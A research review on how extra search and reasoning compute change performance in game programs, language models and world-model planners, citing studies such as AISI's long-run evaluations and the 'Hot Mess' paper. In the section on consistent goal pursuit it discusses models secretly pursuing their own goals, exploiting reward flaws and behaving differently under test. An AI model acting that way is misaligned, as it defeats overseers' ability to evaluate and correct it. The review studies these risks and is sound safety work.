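*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) plots the ratings of several networks for KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, against the number of visits per move. The lines were roughly straight on a logarithmic scale and had similar shapes, so strong and weak networks gained about equally from extra search. Compared with playing without search, the strongest network gained about 325 Elo from 8 playouts per move and about 1,762 from 512. Wang and colleagues estimate that 512 playouts took the program from the level of a weak professional to more than 600 points above the best human player. The estimate assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to others,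 which is not always true. The paper's own attack programs beat KataGo but lose to amateurs.

Braun's chess study covers the widest range of budgets. Braun trained a small network, with 6.32 million parameters, for two and a half days on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. The network played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a strong conventional chess program whose search limit was fixed in each match. Without search, the network was rated 1,658. Its rating rose to 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Running 100,000 searches takes an estimated five seconds or less.

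The first 100 searches added about 800 rating points, and the next thousandfold increase added about 800 more. The last tenfold increase added only 137, enough to score about 69 percent against the same program with a tenth of the search. If chess is typical, a very small search budget removes most of the safety margin that comes from having no search.

Some of the slowdown may come from the way Braun ran the larger searches. To keep the graphics card busy, the program examined four positions at once at 10,000 searches and sixteen at once at 100,000. Searches that run in parallel can't use one another's results to choose their paths, which can make each one less useful. The ratings also depend on an older published calibration of Stockfish, and at 100 searches two Stockfish settings gave estimates 128 points apart. Draws may also have made rating gaps look smaller, since they pull scores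 towards 50 percent, and 56 of the 100 games in the final match were drawn.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested search with a different kind of network in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters only on game records and positions written as text. It can track the board, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each. In "external" search, a separate MCTS program calls the model to evaluate positions. In a chess tournament among the programs tested, the model's rating rose from 1,367 without search to 1,435 with 100 simulations, 1,633 with 1,000 and 1,707 with 2,000. In "internal" search, the model writes out a small search tree as text before it names a move, and larger trees also made it stronger.

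| Program | Game | Search budget | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (Wang and colleagues) | Go | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 240 |
| Braun | Chess | 100 to 1,000 | 469 | 141 |
| Braun | Chess | 1,000 to 10,000 | 189 | 57 |
| Braun | Chess | 10,000 to 100,000 | 137 | 41 |
| Schultz and colleagues | Chess | 100 to 1,000 | 198 | 60 |
| Schultz and colleagues | Hex | 100 to 500 | 164 | 71 |
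| Schultz and colleagues | Connect Four | 100 to 1,000 | 157 | 47 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because each study rated its programs against different opponents. Even so, the value of a doubling clearly varies a lot. In chess, the language model gained less than half as much as Braun's network from the same tenfold increase in search. A likely reason is that it already played very well without search, so search had fewer mistakes to correct.

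A larger search budget does not fully make up for a worse network. Braun also trained a small copy, with about 470,000 parameters, to imitate the full network. With 100,000 searches per move, the copy reached 2,873, slightly below the full network's 2,925 with 1,000 searches. In an earlier experiment, a different small copy trailed its teacher by 176 points when both had 25 searches per move and by 258 when both had 250. The better network gained more from the extra search, whereas KataGo's networks, which play Go, all gained about equally. Predicting how much stronger a system will become with a larger budget therefore requires knowing how good its evaluations are.

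### Where the gains stop

A program can't improve beyond perfect play. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared their agents with a program that solves the game exactly. The agents' ratings followed the straight line until they were within about 10 points of the solver's, then stopped rising. The strongest Hex agents levelled off in the same way. Chess and Go programs may still be far from perfect play.

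A search can also level off far below perfect play. In *AlphaViT*, Fujita (2024) tested plain MCTS in Connect Four, with random playouts instead of a neural network. Its rating rose from 1,048 with 10 simulations per move to 1,510 with 400 and 1,677 with 1,600. It was then 1,674 with 3,200 simulations and 1,708 with 6,400, differences well within the margin of error. In the same study, AlphaZero was rated 2,114 with 200 simulations per move, about 400 points above plain MCTS with 6,400.

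*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) cites a 2006 proof that UCT, the standard form of MCTS, finds the best move if it can search forever. It also cites a 2007 result that in the worst case this can take time that grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. A plateau in playing strength over a few doublings of the search budget is compatible with both results. Such a plateau doesn't show that the system has reached its limit, because a better evaluation could make the same budget far more effective.

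### When looking further ahead gives worse moves

In certain artificial games, programs that look further ahead make worse decisions. Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, in the early 1980s while studying minimax, an older search method. A minimax program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores every position it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best option.

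Searching deeper can make a program's evaluation of a position less accurate, because the search picks the best of many uncertain scores. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves and all of them lose, but the program mistakes a losing position for a winning one 10 percent of the time. If it evaluates the current position directly, it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly scoring it as a win. If it looks one move ahead, it makes that mistake whenever any of the 30 evaluations is wrong, which has a 96 percent chance of happening if the errors are independent. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, and a deeper search repeats the selection at every level.

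Nguyen and Ramanujan report that Nau and colleagues later traced this pathology to three conditions. It is worst when players have many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and when the evaluation can give only a few distinct scores. The artificial games of the 1980s met the second condition in an extreme form, because their designers assigned wins and losses to the final positions independently. In most real games, a position one move away from a good position is usually good too. The scores of neighbouring positions then tend to share the same errors, which leaves the ranking of the moves intact. Nau and others showed that adding this similarity to the artificial games removed the pathology. Nau's group found it in parts of chess and in some variants of the game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

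Nguyen and Ramanujan show that MCTS does not always escape the problem, even though it takes averages instead of assuming best play at every step. They invented a family of games in which every position is a definite win or loss. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. At a critical rate of zero there are no bad moves, and at a rate of one only one move keeps the win.

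At a critical rate of one, standard MCTS can provably choose worse moves with a larger budget, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. The proof applies to searches that put very heavy weight on exploration. Such a search spreads its visits almost evenly, so the value it gives a move is close to the share of winning positions in the tree below. Far enough down, this share is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one. A larger search includes more of these deep positions in its average, which hides the immediate difference between the two moves that a small search would pick up.

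The proof requires an unrealistically large exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 positions, while Fujita used 0.5 in a nearly identical formula. However, Nguyen and Ramanujan also report pathology in experiments on a range of these games. They used deep Stockfish searches to measure critical rates in chess too, and the rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. Many chess positions are therefore as unforgiving as their artificial games, yet chess programs gain from search. An unforgiving game is evidently not enough to make search harmful at ordinary settings.

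### Exact rules and an exact goal

All of these programs have two advantages that a planner outside a game usually lacks. The first is exact rules. When a conventional chess program simulates 20 moves, it reaches exactly the position those moves would produce on a real board. The only uncertainty is who is winning there and what the opponent will do. Deeper search also reaches more finished games, whose results are certain. A robot arm's planner, by contrast, makes less reliable predictions the further ahead it looks.

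The language model that Schultz and colleagues trained is a partial exception, because it had to learn the rules. In chess it could search without a separate program to supply the legal moves or the next position. It predicted the next position correctly 99.6 percent of the time even on randomly generated boards that would never arise in normal play. For Hex, the team had not trained this ability adequately, so they went back to using a game engine. They also had large numbers of recorded positions to train on and strong game programs to label the value of each move, which they list as a limitation because many other tasks have no such data or solvers.

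The second advantage is that the goal is exact. A chess player wants checkmate, so a program that forces checkmate has done what was intended as well as met its stated objective. The network's estimate of who is winning is only a proxy, but the search keeps testing it against later positions and final results.

Braun's study shows by accident what can go wrong when a program trains on estimates instead of actual game results. An earlier version of the program left the late stages of long games out of its main training targets and searched them only shallowly, so that noisy positions from very long endings would not dominate the training data. The network became poor at finishing games it was winning, so more games ran into the length limit. The program labelled these unfinished games with the estimate from a shallow search and trained on that estimate as if it were the result. At the worst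 point, around 30 percent of games hit the limit and more than a third of new training positions carried such a label. The bad labels made the network worse at finishing games, which produced more bad labels. The program recovered after Braun put the endgame positions back, ran a full search at the cutoff and made several other changes.

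## Do language models gain in the same way from longer reasoning?

Language models can also use more test-time compute on a question. Since late 2024, AI companies have released "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers usually measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. More tokens raise accuracy on many tasks, but the gains shrink as the reasoning gets longer, much as they do with more search in board games. On other tasks, more tokens make no difference or make the answers worse.

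### Three ways to spend tokens

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, separate three methods that often go by the same name.

The model can write one longer chain of reasoning. It may correct a mistake and change course, but it follows only one line of work at a time. If it misreads the question at the start, it has to correct the error later in the same chain.

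A language model can also write many complete answers and use a rule to pick one. The rule may be a vote, in which the most common answer wins; a checker, such as a program that runs the proposed code; or a learned scorer, as in best-of-N sampling.

Finally, the system can search over partial solutions. It scores several unfinished answers, extends the promising ones and drops the rest, sometimes with the same MCTS that game programs use. This can save a lot of computation, but if the system drops every path to the right answer, searching longer won't find it.

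Search over partial solutions is the closest of these methods to a planner's search. The scorer serves as the planning cost, and selection compounds from step to step, as in CEM. Best-of-N with a learned scorer also works like a planner and is just as vulnerable to flaws in the score. Hariri and colleagues warn that an incomplete checker can also let wrong answers through as N grows.

A vote strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer, rather than maximising a score. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time, a vote among 101 samples is right about 98 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the vote is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

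A single long chain of reasoning is the least like a planner. The model may compare alternatives as it writes, but it doesn't use a fixed cost function to choose between them. Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, and the same limit applies to voting, because the winning answer has to be among the samples. The limit doesn't apply to a long chain, where each step changes what comes next and the model can reach an answer it would almost never have given straight away.

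### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the widest measurements of long runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI data on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, bringing the total to 12 models.

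On the five main benchmarks, each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. When a run grew too long, the system replaced its earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but if it kept repeating itself, a separate model ended the run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission, either whether the answer was right or what partial score it had earned. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the system had saved the answer. Every model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

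The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level to the largest one tested. Because some of these increases are much larger than others, the fourth column gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 | All six |
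| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 | One or two |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 | None |

The gain on TerminalBench is small partly because the range, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, is only a 1.4-fold increase. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that a tenfold increase, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, raised performance by about 25 percent on software tasks and about 22 percent on mathematics and academic questions. These are probably relative gains, since the 11.7-point rise on FrontierMath, to an average of about 62 percent, is a relative improvement of around 23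 percent. The FrontierMath figures are rough because they rest on only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget. Around 8 percent of the tasks required budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI suggests that the rise is smooth because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A bigger budget lets the agent complete longer tasks, so the average success rate can rise smoothly even if each task has its own token threshold.

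AISI explains the plateau on HealthBench by saying that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. This fits most of the table, but missing feedback can't be the whole reason. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models their HealthBench score after every submission, the gain from a larger budget was still only about half a point. McFadyen and colleagues mention that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge the questions required, or that the grading may have hidden improvements.

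Humanity's Last Exam is an exception of a different kind. The models had no tools there, yet they kept improving, largely by submitting many short answers. Resubmitting added 9 points when the models weren't told whether their answers were right and 25 points when they were. The larger figure overstates what they could do without that feedback, which people don't get in an ordinary exam.

### Newer models gain more

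Newer models solved more tasks when given large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of this to the newer models solving harder tasks and doing so more consistently from one attempt to the next. Token savings were less regular, with no significant trend on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

In AISI's tests on short cybersecurity tasks, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens had an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. The estimated trend over the past year's models was also around 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so a safety test with a small budget can underestimate both what models can do today and how fast they are improving. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

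Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in five open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Success at adding up a list of numbers fell roughly exponentially as the list grew. The decline was slower in larger models, with a characteristic length that rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Larger models could therefore handle longer problems, but they used about as many tokens per correct answer as smaller ones.

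Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, offers a mathematical reason why training might increase the benefit of repeated attempts. In this simplified model, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k^(−β). Making ten times as many attempts leaves 32 percent of the failures if β is 0.5, and 10 percent if β is 1. Training raises β, so better language models should gain more from each tenfold increase in attempts, until β reaches a ceiling set by how many extremely hard tasks there are.

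This theory assumes a perfect checker and independent attempts, and AISI's results for independent attempts look different. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget among ten attempts, the benefit over a single run was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with the split budget than with a single run. This suggests that recent progress came mainly from making better use of one long run, although it doesn't directly test Levi's prediction because each attempt got a tenth of the tokens.

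### Plateaus in every release period

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It examines whether longer reasoning could undermine proposed legal limits on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla collected public results on four benchmarks, mostly science, mathematics and expert questions, and grouped them by the number of tokens each model had used. As token use increased, the average score of the ten best models in each group rose, then levelled off or fell. This pattern held for models from every half-year period in the data.

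Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To measure the trade-off, Ruiloba Portilla read off how many tokens different models needed to score 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and concluded that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to reach the same score.

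That exchange rate is uncertain. The essay's two token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of about 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude. But tokens aren't a direct measure of compute. A model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token, so the true rate in compute may be lower. The result also comes from one score on one benchmark, and developers don't publish the training compute of most closed models. The rate does fall within the one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier, which the essay quotes.

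The rate also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which had about nine times the training compute. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on a test of customer-service conversations the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one.

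The plateaus and AISI's rising curves need not conflict, because they measure different things. AISI followed the same model on the same tasks as its budget grew, and let it keep going with summaries and new submissions. Ruiloba Portilla compared different models, each stopping where it normally does. A model that writes two million tokens may be verbose rather than good, so a falling curve across models doesn't show that a particular model would have done better by stopping earlier. The essay also leaves out repeated sampling.

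The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. On Humanity's Last Exam, which both used, five of AISI's six models levelled off before 5 million tokens without feedback. In both studies, the useful token budget also grew over time. On FrontierMath, AISI's two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data the token count of the top-scoring model generally rose over time. Every generation of models can therefore level off, even if each new one does so with more tokens and at a higher score.

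A curve that is straight on a logarithmic scale of tokens has diminishing returns even if it never levels off. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens takes 9 million more, and the next equal gain takes another 90 million. A fixed model therefore becomes harder and harder to strengthen by giving it more tokens, which slows the loss of weak search as a safety margin. But the margin also shrinks when developers release a model that gets more out of the same number of tokens.

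### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two, but the question also includes irrelevant statements about probabilities.

They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they asked the model for more or less thinking. In the "natural" version, they let the model choose, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to around 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning in both versions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70 to 30 percent with longer reasoning when the question contained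 five distractions, but only in the natural version.

The distinction matters because a model that is already confused may write more, in which case cutting it short wouldn't help. This could explain the result for DeepSeek R1. But Claude Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers asked for more reasoning, so the extra length probably caused some of its decline.

The effect varied widely by model and task. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the fruit questions and improved with more reasoning when the distractions were snippets of code. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, the models kept their high accuracy however long they reasoned. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led them from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant clues. Including a few worked examples in the question largely fixed this.

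Two later studies help show when longer answers are less accurate. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural version of the test on four existing benchmarks. Longer answers were less accurate on two of them and more accurate on the other two, but they were less accurate on all four when carefully chosen distractions were added. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty and found that length mattered mainly for those a model solves some of the time. Models solved the easy questions and failed the hardest ones regardless of length. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers.

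Comparing long and short answers to different questions is less informative, because models write more on harder problems, as *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) confirms. Long answers would therefore be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning helped.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models' chains of reasoning after every step and made them answer from what they had written so far. Models often had the right answer early and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Stopping each chain at its first correct answer would have raised average accuracy on questions with images by nearly 10 points. That is impossible in practice because it requires already knowing the answer, and some of the early answers must have been lucky guesses. But luck is unlikely to explain all of them, because models abandoned right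 answers more often on open questions, which are hard to guess, than on multiple-choice ones. Simple methods of stopping early saved tokens but did not prevent these reversals.

AISI's curves could not have shown a decline of this kind, because each run was scored on its best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks in the runs without feedback. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then moved away from them. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers. The curves therefore measure the best answer a model can find at some point in a long run, and someone who can't check the answers may get a worse one.

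A planner over-optimizes when it keeps finding plans with better scores while the real results get worse. None of the failures above fit that description. A model that miscounts fruit after reading about probabilities is distracted from the question and isn't improving any score. Inverse scaling is therefore weak evidence about what a planner would do with a larger search budget and a flawed cost function.

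### Does more reasoning make a model pursue one goal more consistently?

The worry about strong search applies to systems that keep pursuing the same wrong objective. A planner does this by construction if its objective is wrong. A language model has no explicit planning objective, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether its failures consistently serve one objective.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

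error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The study defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 for a model whose answers are right on average but scatter widely.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions could have explained this, so they also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer half was more incoherent but about as accurate.

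Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer on their own. Larger reasoning budgets, however, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. So the study doesn't show that giving a model more compute makes its failures more random.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were as scattered or slightly more so. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that used a simple form of gradient descent. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which they interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it steadily. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

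In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the paper's measure of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, yet it would almost always be right. RobertM argues that such a score is no reassurance about a highly capable system's goals. He also criticises the optimizer experiment, arguing that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

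A short calculation supports the first objection. It uses the squared-error version of the measure, which Hägele and colleagues also ran, with similar results. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90 percent of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 10 percent. Its squared bias is then 0.02 and its variance 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Its errors are all identical, but it scores as highly incoherent because they are rare. A model that pursued the same harmful goal in one run out of ten would get the same score. The rarity of errors doesn't explain why incoherence rose with reasoning length, because accuracy fell on the longer questions, and in this example lower accuracy alone would reduce the score.

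*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes another reason for that rise. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can support more of them. Longer chains of reasoning would then end in more varied answers whichever model wrote them, so the experiment's results would reflect the questions more than the models.

In replies under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the study's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had misled readers and that parts of their summary had gone too far, and they revised it. They defended the main idea, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce total errors but do little to control how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. They added that a model that secretly and consistently pursued its own goal would show up as bias, so the method doesn't rule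 out such models by assumption.

This last point holds only if the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere. The measure also compares separate runs, but a single run can cause many kinds of harm. An agent that works on a task for hours may follow a bad plan from start to finish, even if another copy would have chosen a different one.

When Hägele and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from o4-mini and averaged them, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. The combined system made fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors were systematic.

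The study provides the least evidence about badly specified training objectives, the case most relevant to a planner with a flawed objective. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives behind their tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well. If an objective is badly specified, they expect the resulting error to dominate as models improve, because better training removes the other errors but not this one. They therefore recommend more work on badly chosen training goals and on models that exploit flaws in their rewards.

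## What limits today's planners over learned world models?

Chess programs and language models keep improving with more compute, though each increase helps less than the last. Planners over learned world models, like the one that moves a robot arm towards a goal shown in a photograph, often stop improving much sooner. On the standard test tasks, they usually need to consider only a few thousand plans per decision, and sometimes a few hundred. Beyond that, success depends mainly on how far ahead they look, how they measure distance from the goal, and whether they have a nearby target.

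### Success as the number of candidates grows

Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, tested budgets of 1 to 256 candidate plans per round on four simulated tasks. The tasks were to travel between two connected rooms (TwoRooms), push a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), move a cube with a robot arm (Cube) and bring the tip of a jointed arm to a target (Reacher). The baseline was LeWorldModel, the small world model of Maes and colleagues. Every search ran for 30 rounds, so at the largest budget the planner scored 7,680 plans per decision. The table gives the baseline's success rates in percent, each from 150 episodes.

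| Task | Planner | 1 candidate | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | MPPI | 13 | 41 | 60 | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| TwoRooms | CEM | 13 | 55 | 57 | 79 | 77 | 78 |
| Push-T | MPPI | 0 | 31 | 57 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| Push-T | CEM | 0 | 35 | 56 | 83 | 89 | 87 |
| Cube | MPPI | 45 | 46 | 47 | 51 | 59 | 64 |
| Cube | CEM | 45 | 50 | 55 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| Reacher | MPPI | 2 | 46 | 45 | 37 | 65 | 73 |
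| Reacher | CEM | 2 | 44 | 65 | 75 | 83 | 85 |

With MPPI, success in TwoRooms rose from 13 percent with one candidate plan to 95 percent with more candidates. The one-candidate planner does no real search. Its candidate list always includes its current plan, so it only scores the all-zero plan it starts with. On Cube, that plan already succeeds 45 percent of the time, and using 256 candidates adds only 19 percentage points.

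The MPPI curve in TwoRooms flattens because few failures are left. From 32 candidates on, each doubling removed about a third of the remaining failures. On Push-T, however, MPPI reaches 57 percent with eight candidates and is still near 60 with 256. CEM reaches 87 percent there with the same world model and cost function, so the model can't be the reason. One difference is that this version of MPPI adds equally strong noise in every round, while CEM narrows its sampling from round to round. In TwoRooms, MPPI does better than CEM, which stalls below 80 percent. A plateau for one search method is therefore weak evidence of what the world model could support.

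The number of plans a planner tries can also be a poor guide to how well it performs. Gradient descent improved a single plan 100 times and succeeded in 85 percent of Push-T episodes, nearly as many as CEM with 7,680 plans. In TwoRooms, gradient descent succeeded in only 41 percent.

Fu and Ning also trained an amortized planner, a small network that proposes a plan in one pass. Without any search, its proposals succeeded in 85 percent of Push-T episodes, 79 percent of Reacher episodes and every episode of Cube and TwoRooms. The test episodes came from the same kind of recorded data that the network had learned from, which probably inflated these success rates. Still, a system can plan well without search if a network has learned to propose good plans.

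Starting MPPI from these proposals often made results worse. On Cube, success fell from 100 to 61 percent with eight candidates and recovered to 90 percent with 256. Perhaps a few noisy samples make a good plan worse, while a larger number average the noise out. On Push-T, success did not recover and ended at 62 percent, about the same as MPPI without a proposal. With the same start, CEM ended at 92 percent.

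### Certifying a smaller budget

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how far they could cut a default budget of 9,000 plans per decision before success suffered. They tested five world-model systems, each with its own planner, on versions of the same four tasks. For each of 16 combinations of system and task, they looked for a smaller budget that would lower the success rate by at most two percentage points. The chosen budgets ranged from 3.3 to 80 percent of the default and averaged 30 percent. Each cell below gives the chosen budget as a share of the default, then the success rates with the default and chosen budgets on 100 new episodes.

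| System | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 50% (85 → 88) | 13.3% (71 → 74) | 80% (82 → 82) | 30% (91 → 91) |
| Fast-LeWM | 26.7% (95 → 89) | 13.3% (68 → 73) | 80% (82 → 81) | 50% (94 → 94) |
| PRISM | 26.7% (88 → 89) | 6.7% (78 → 82) | not tested | not tested |
| C-JEPA | 26.7% (82 → 79) | 40% (82 → 85) | not tested | not tested |
| INTACT | 26.7% (95 → 94) | 3.3% (98 → 100) | 3.3% (85 → 100) | 3.3% (100 → 100) |

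The smaller budget scored higher in eight of the 16 combinations and lower in four. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but INTACT's difference on Reacher is too large. With 300 plans it succeeded in all 100 episodes, and with 9,000 it failed in 15 of them. If the budget made no difference, a 15-to-0 split would turn up about once in 16,000 comparisons. INTACT starts its search from a plan proposed by a trained network, and the extra rounds change that plan to improve its predicted result. On this task a better predicted result evidently did not mean a better plan, perhaps because errors in the model make some bad plans look good.

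Li and colleagues certify a budget with a paired test:

1. Run the smaller budget and the default on the same episodes, with the same starts and goals.
2. Count the "broken" episodes, which only the default solves, and the "rescued" ones, which only the smaller budget solves.
3. Calculate the probability that the true loss, meaning the share broken minus the share rescued, is at most two points.
4. Accept the budget if this probability reaches 95 percent, and reject it if the probability of a larger loss does. Otherwise run more episodes, checking again after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.
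5. If the budget fails, or is still undecided after 100 episodes, try the next larger one.

The probability in step 3 comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about shares that add up to one. Its parameters are the numbers of rescued, broken and unchanged episodes, each plus one half. The probability is the fraction of 100,000 draws from this distribution that give a loss of two points or less.

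With PRISM on Cube, for example, the default solved 85 of 100 episodes and a budget of 300 plans solved 83. That loss is within the tolerance, but the 300-plan budget solved 10 episodes that the default failed and failed 12 that the default solved, so the probability that the true loss is small enough is only 50 percent. A budget of 600 plans gained 13 episodes and lost 6, which gave a probability of 98 percent and passed. A budget of 1,200 plans also beat the default, but its probability of 91 percent would have missed the threshold.

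Failure on this task seems to depend more on random sampling than on a fixed set of hard starting positions. If the 600-plan and 9,000-plan searches had failed independently, the larger search would have succeeded on about 14 episodes where the smaller one failed, and failed on about 7 where the smaller one succeeded. The actual counts were 13 and 6.

A certificate from this test is weaker evidence than "95 percent" suggests. The procedure tries many budgets, checks each one several times and keeps the first that looks good enough, so it favours lucky results, as in the optimizer's curse. Two certificates for PRISM on Push-T came after only 20 episodes. When Li and colleagues included all 100, the probabilities fell from 96 percent to 51 and 80 percent. The two runs also certified different budgets, 3,300 and 1,800 plans. On new episodes, two of the 16 combinations lost more than two points.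 Fast-LeWM lost six on Push-T, and C-JEPA lost three. The figures are good evidence that the default budget is often wasteful, but only rough estimates of how much search each task needs.

A planner can succeed equally often with different amounts of search and still behave differently. INTACT solved 96 percent of one set of 100 Push-T episodes with either 2,400 or 9,000 plans, but its first actions differed between the two settings in every episode. A test that measures only success could miss a change in how a system reaches its goals.

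### The plannable range

In Fu and Ning's tests, the goal is a frame recorded 25 steps after the start, and the planner looks 25 steps ahead, so a plan can reach the goal within the rollout. Robots often face goals much further away, and *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* examines planning for such goals.

The researchers used 16 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door, turning a dial and pushing an object to a target. An expert program completes each task in 16 to 53 control steps, typically about 33. Each world model combined one of five pretrained image or video encoders with a predictor trained on these tasks.

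To measure how far ahead a model gives useful guidance, the researchers took an expert's next five control steps and 100 random alternatives. The world model predicted the result of each. The score was the closest that the predicted states came to a target frame, recorded L steps later in the expert's demonstration:

J = min over k from 1 to K of [1 − cos(ẑ_k, z_L)]

Here K is the rollout horizon, normally five, ẑ_k is the predicted representation after k steps, and z_L is the encoded target. The expression in brackets is zero when the two representations point in the same direction. The researchers called the ranking reliable if, on average, at most 10 of the 100 random sequences beat the expert's. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which the ranking is reliable.

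With a five-step rollout, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. When the target was 20 steps away, an average of 33 of the 100 random sequences scored better than the expert's. On a drawer-closing task, 75 did, so the cost function favoured the wrong actions. For six of the 16 tasks, the range reached 20 steps, the furthest tested.

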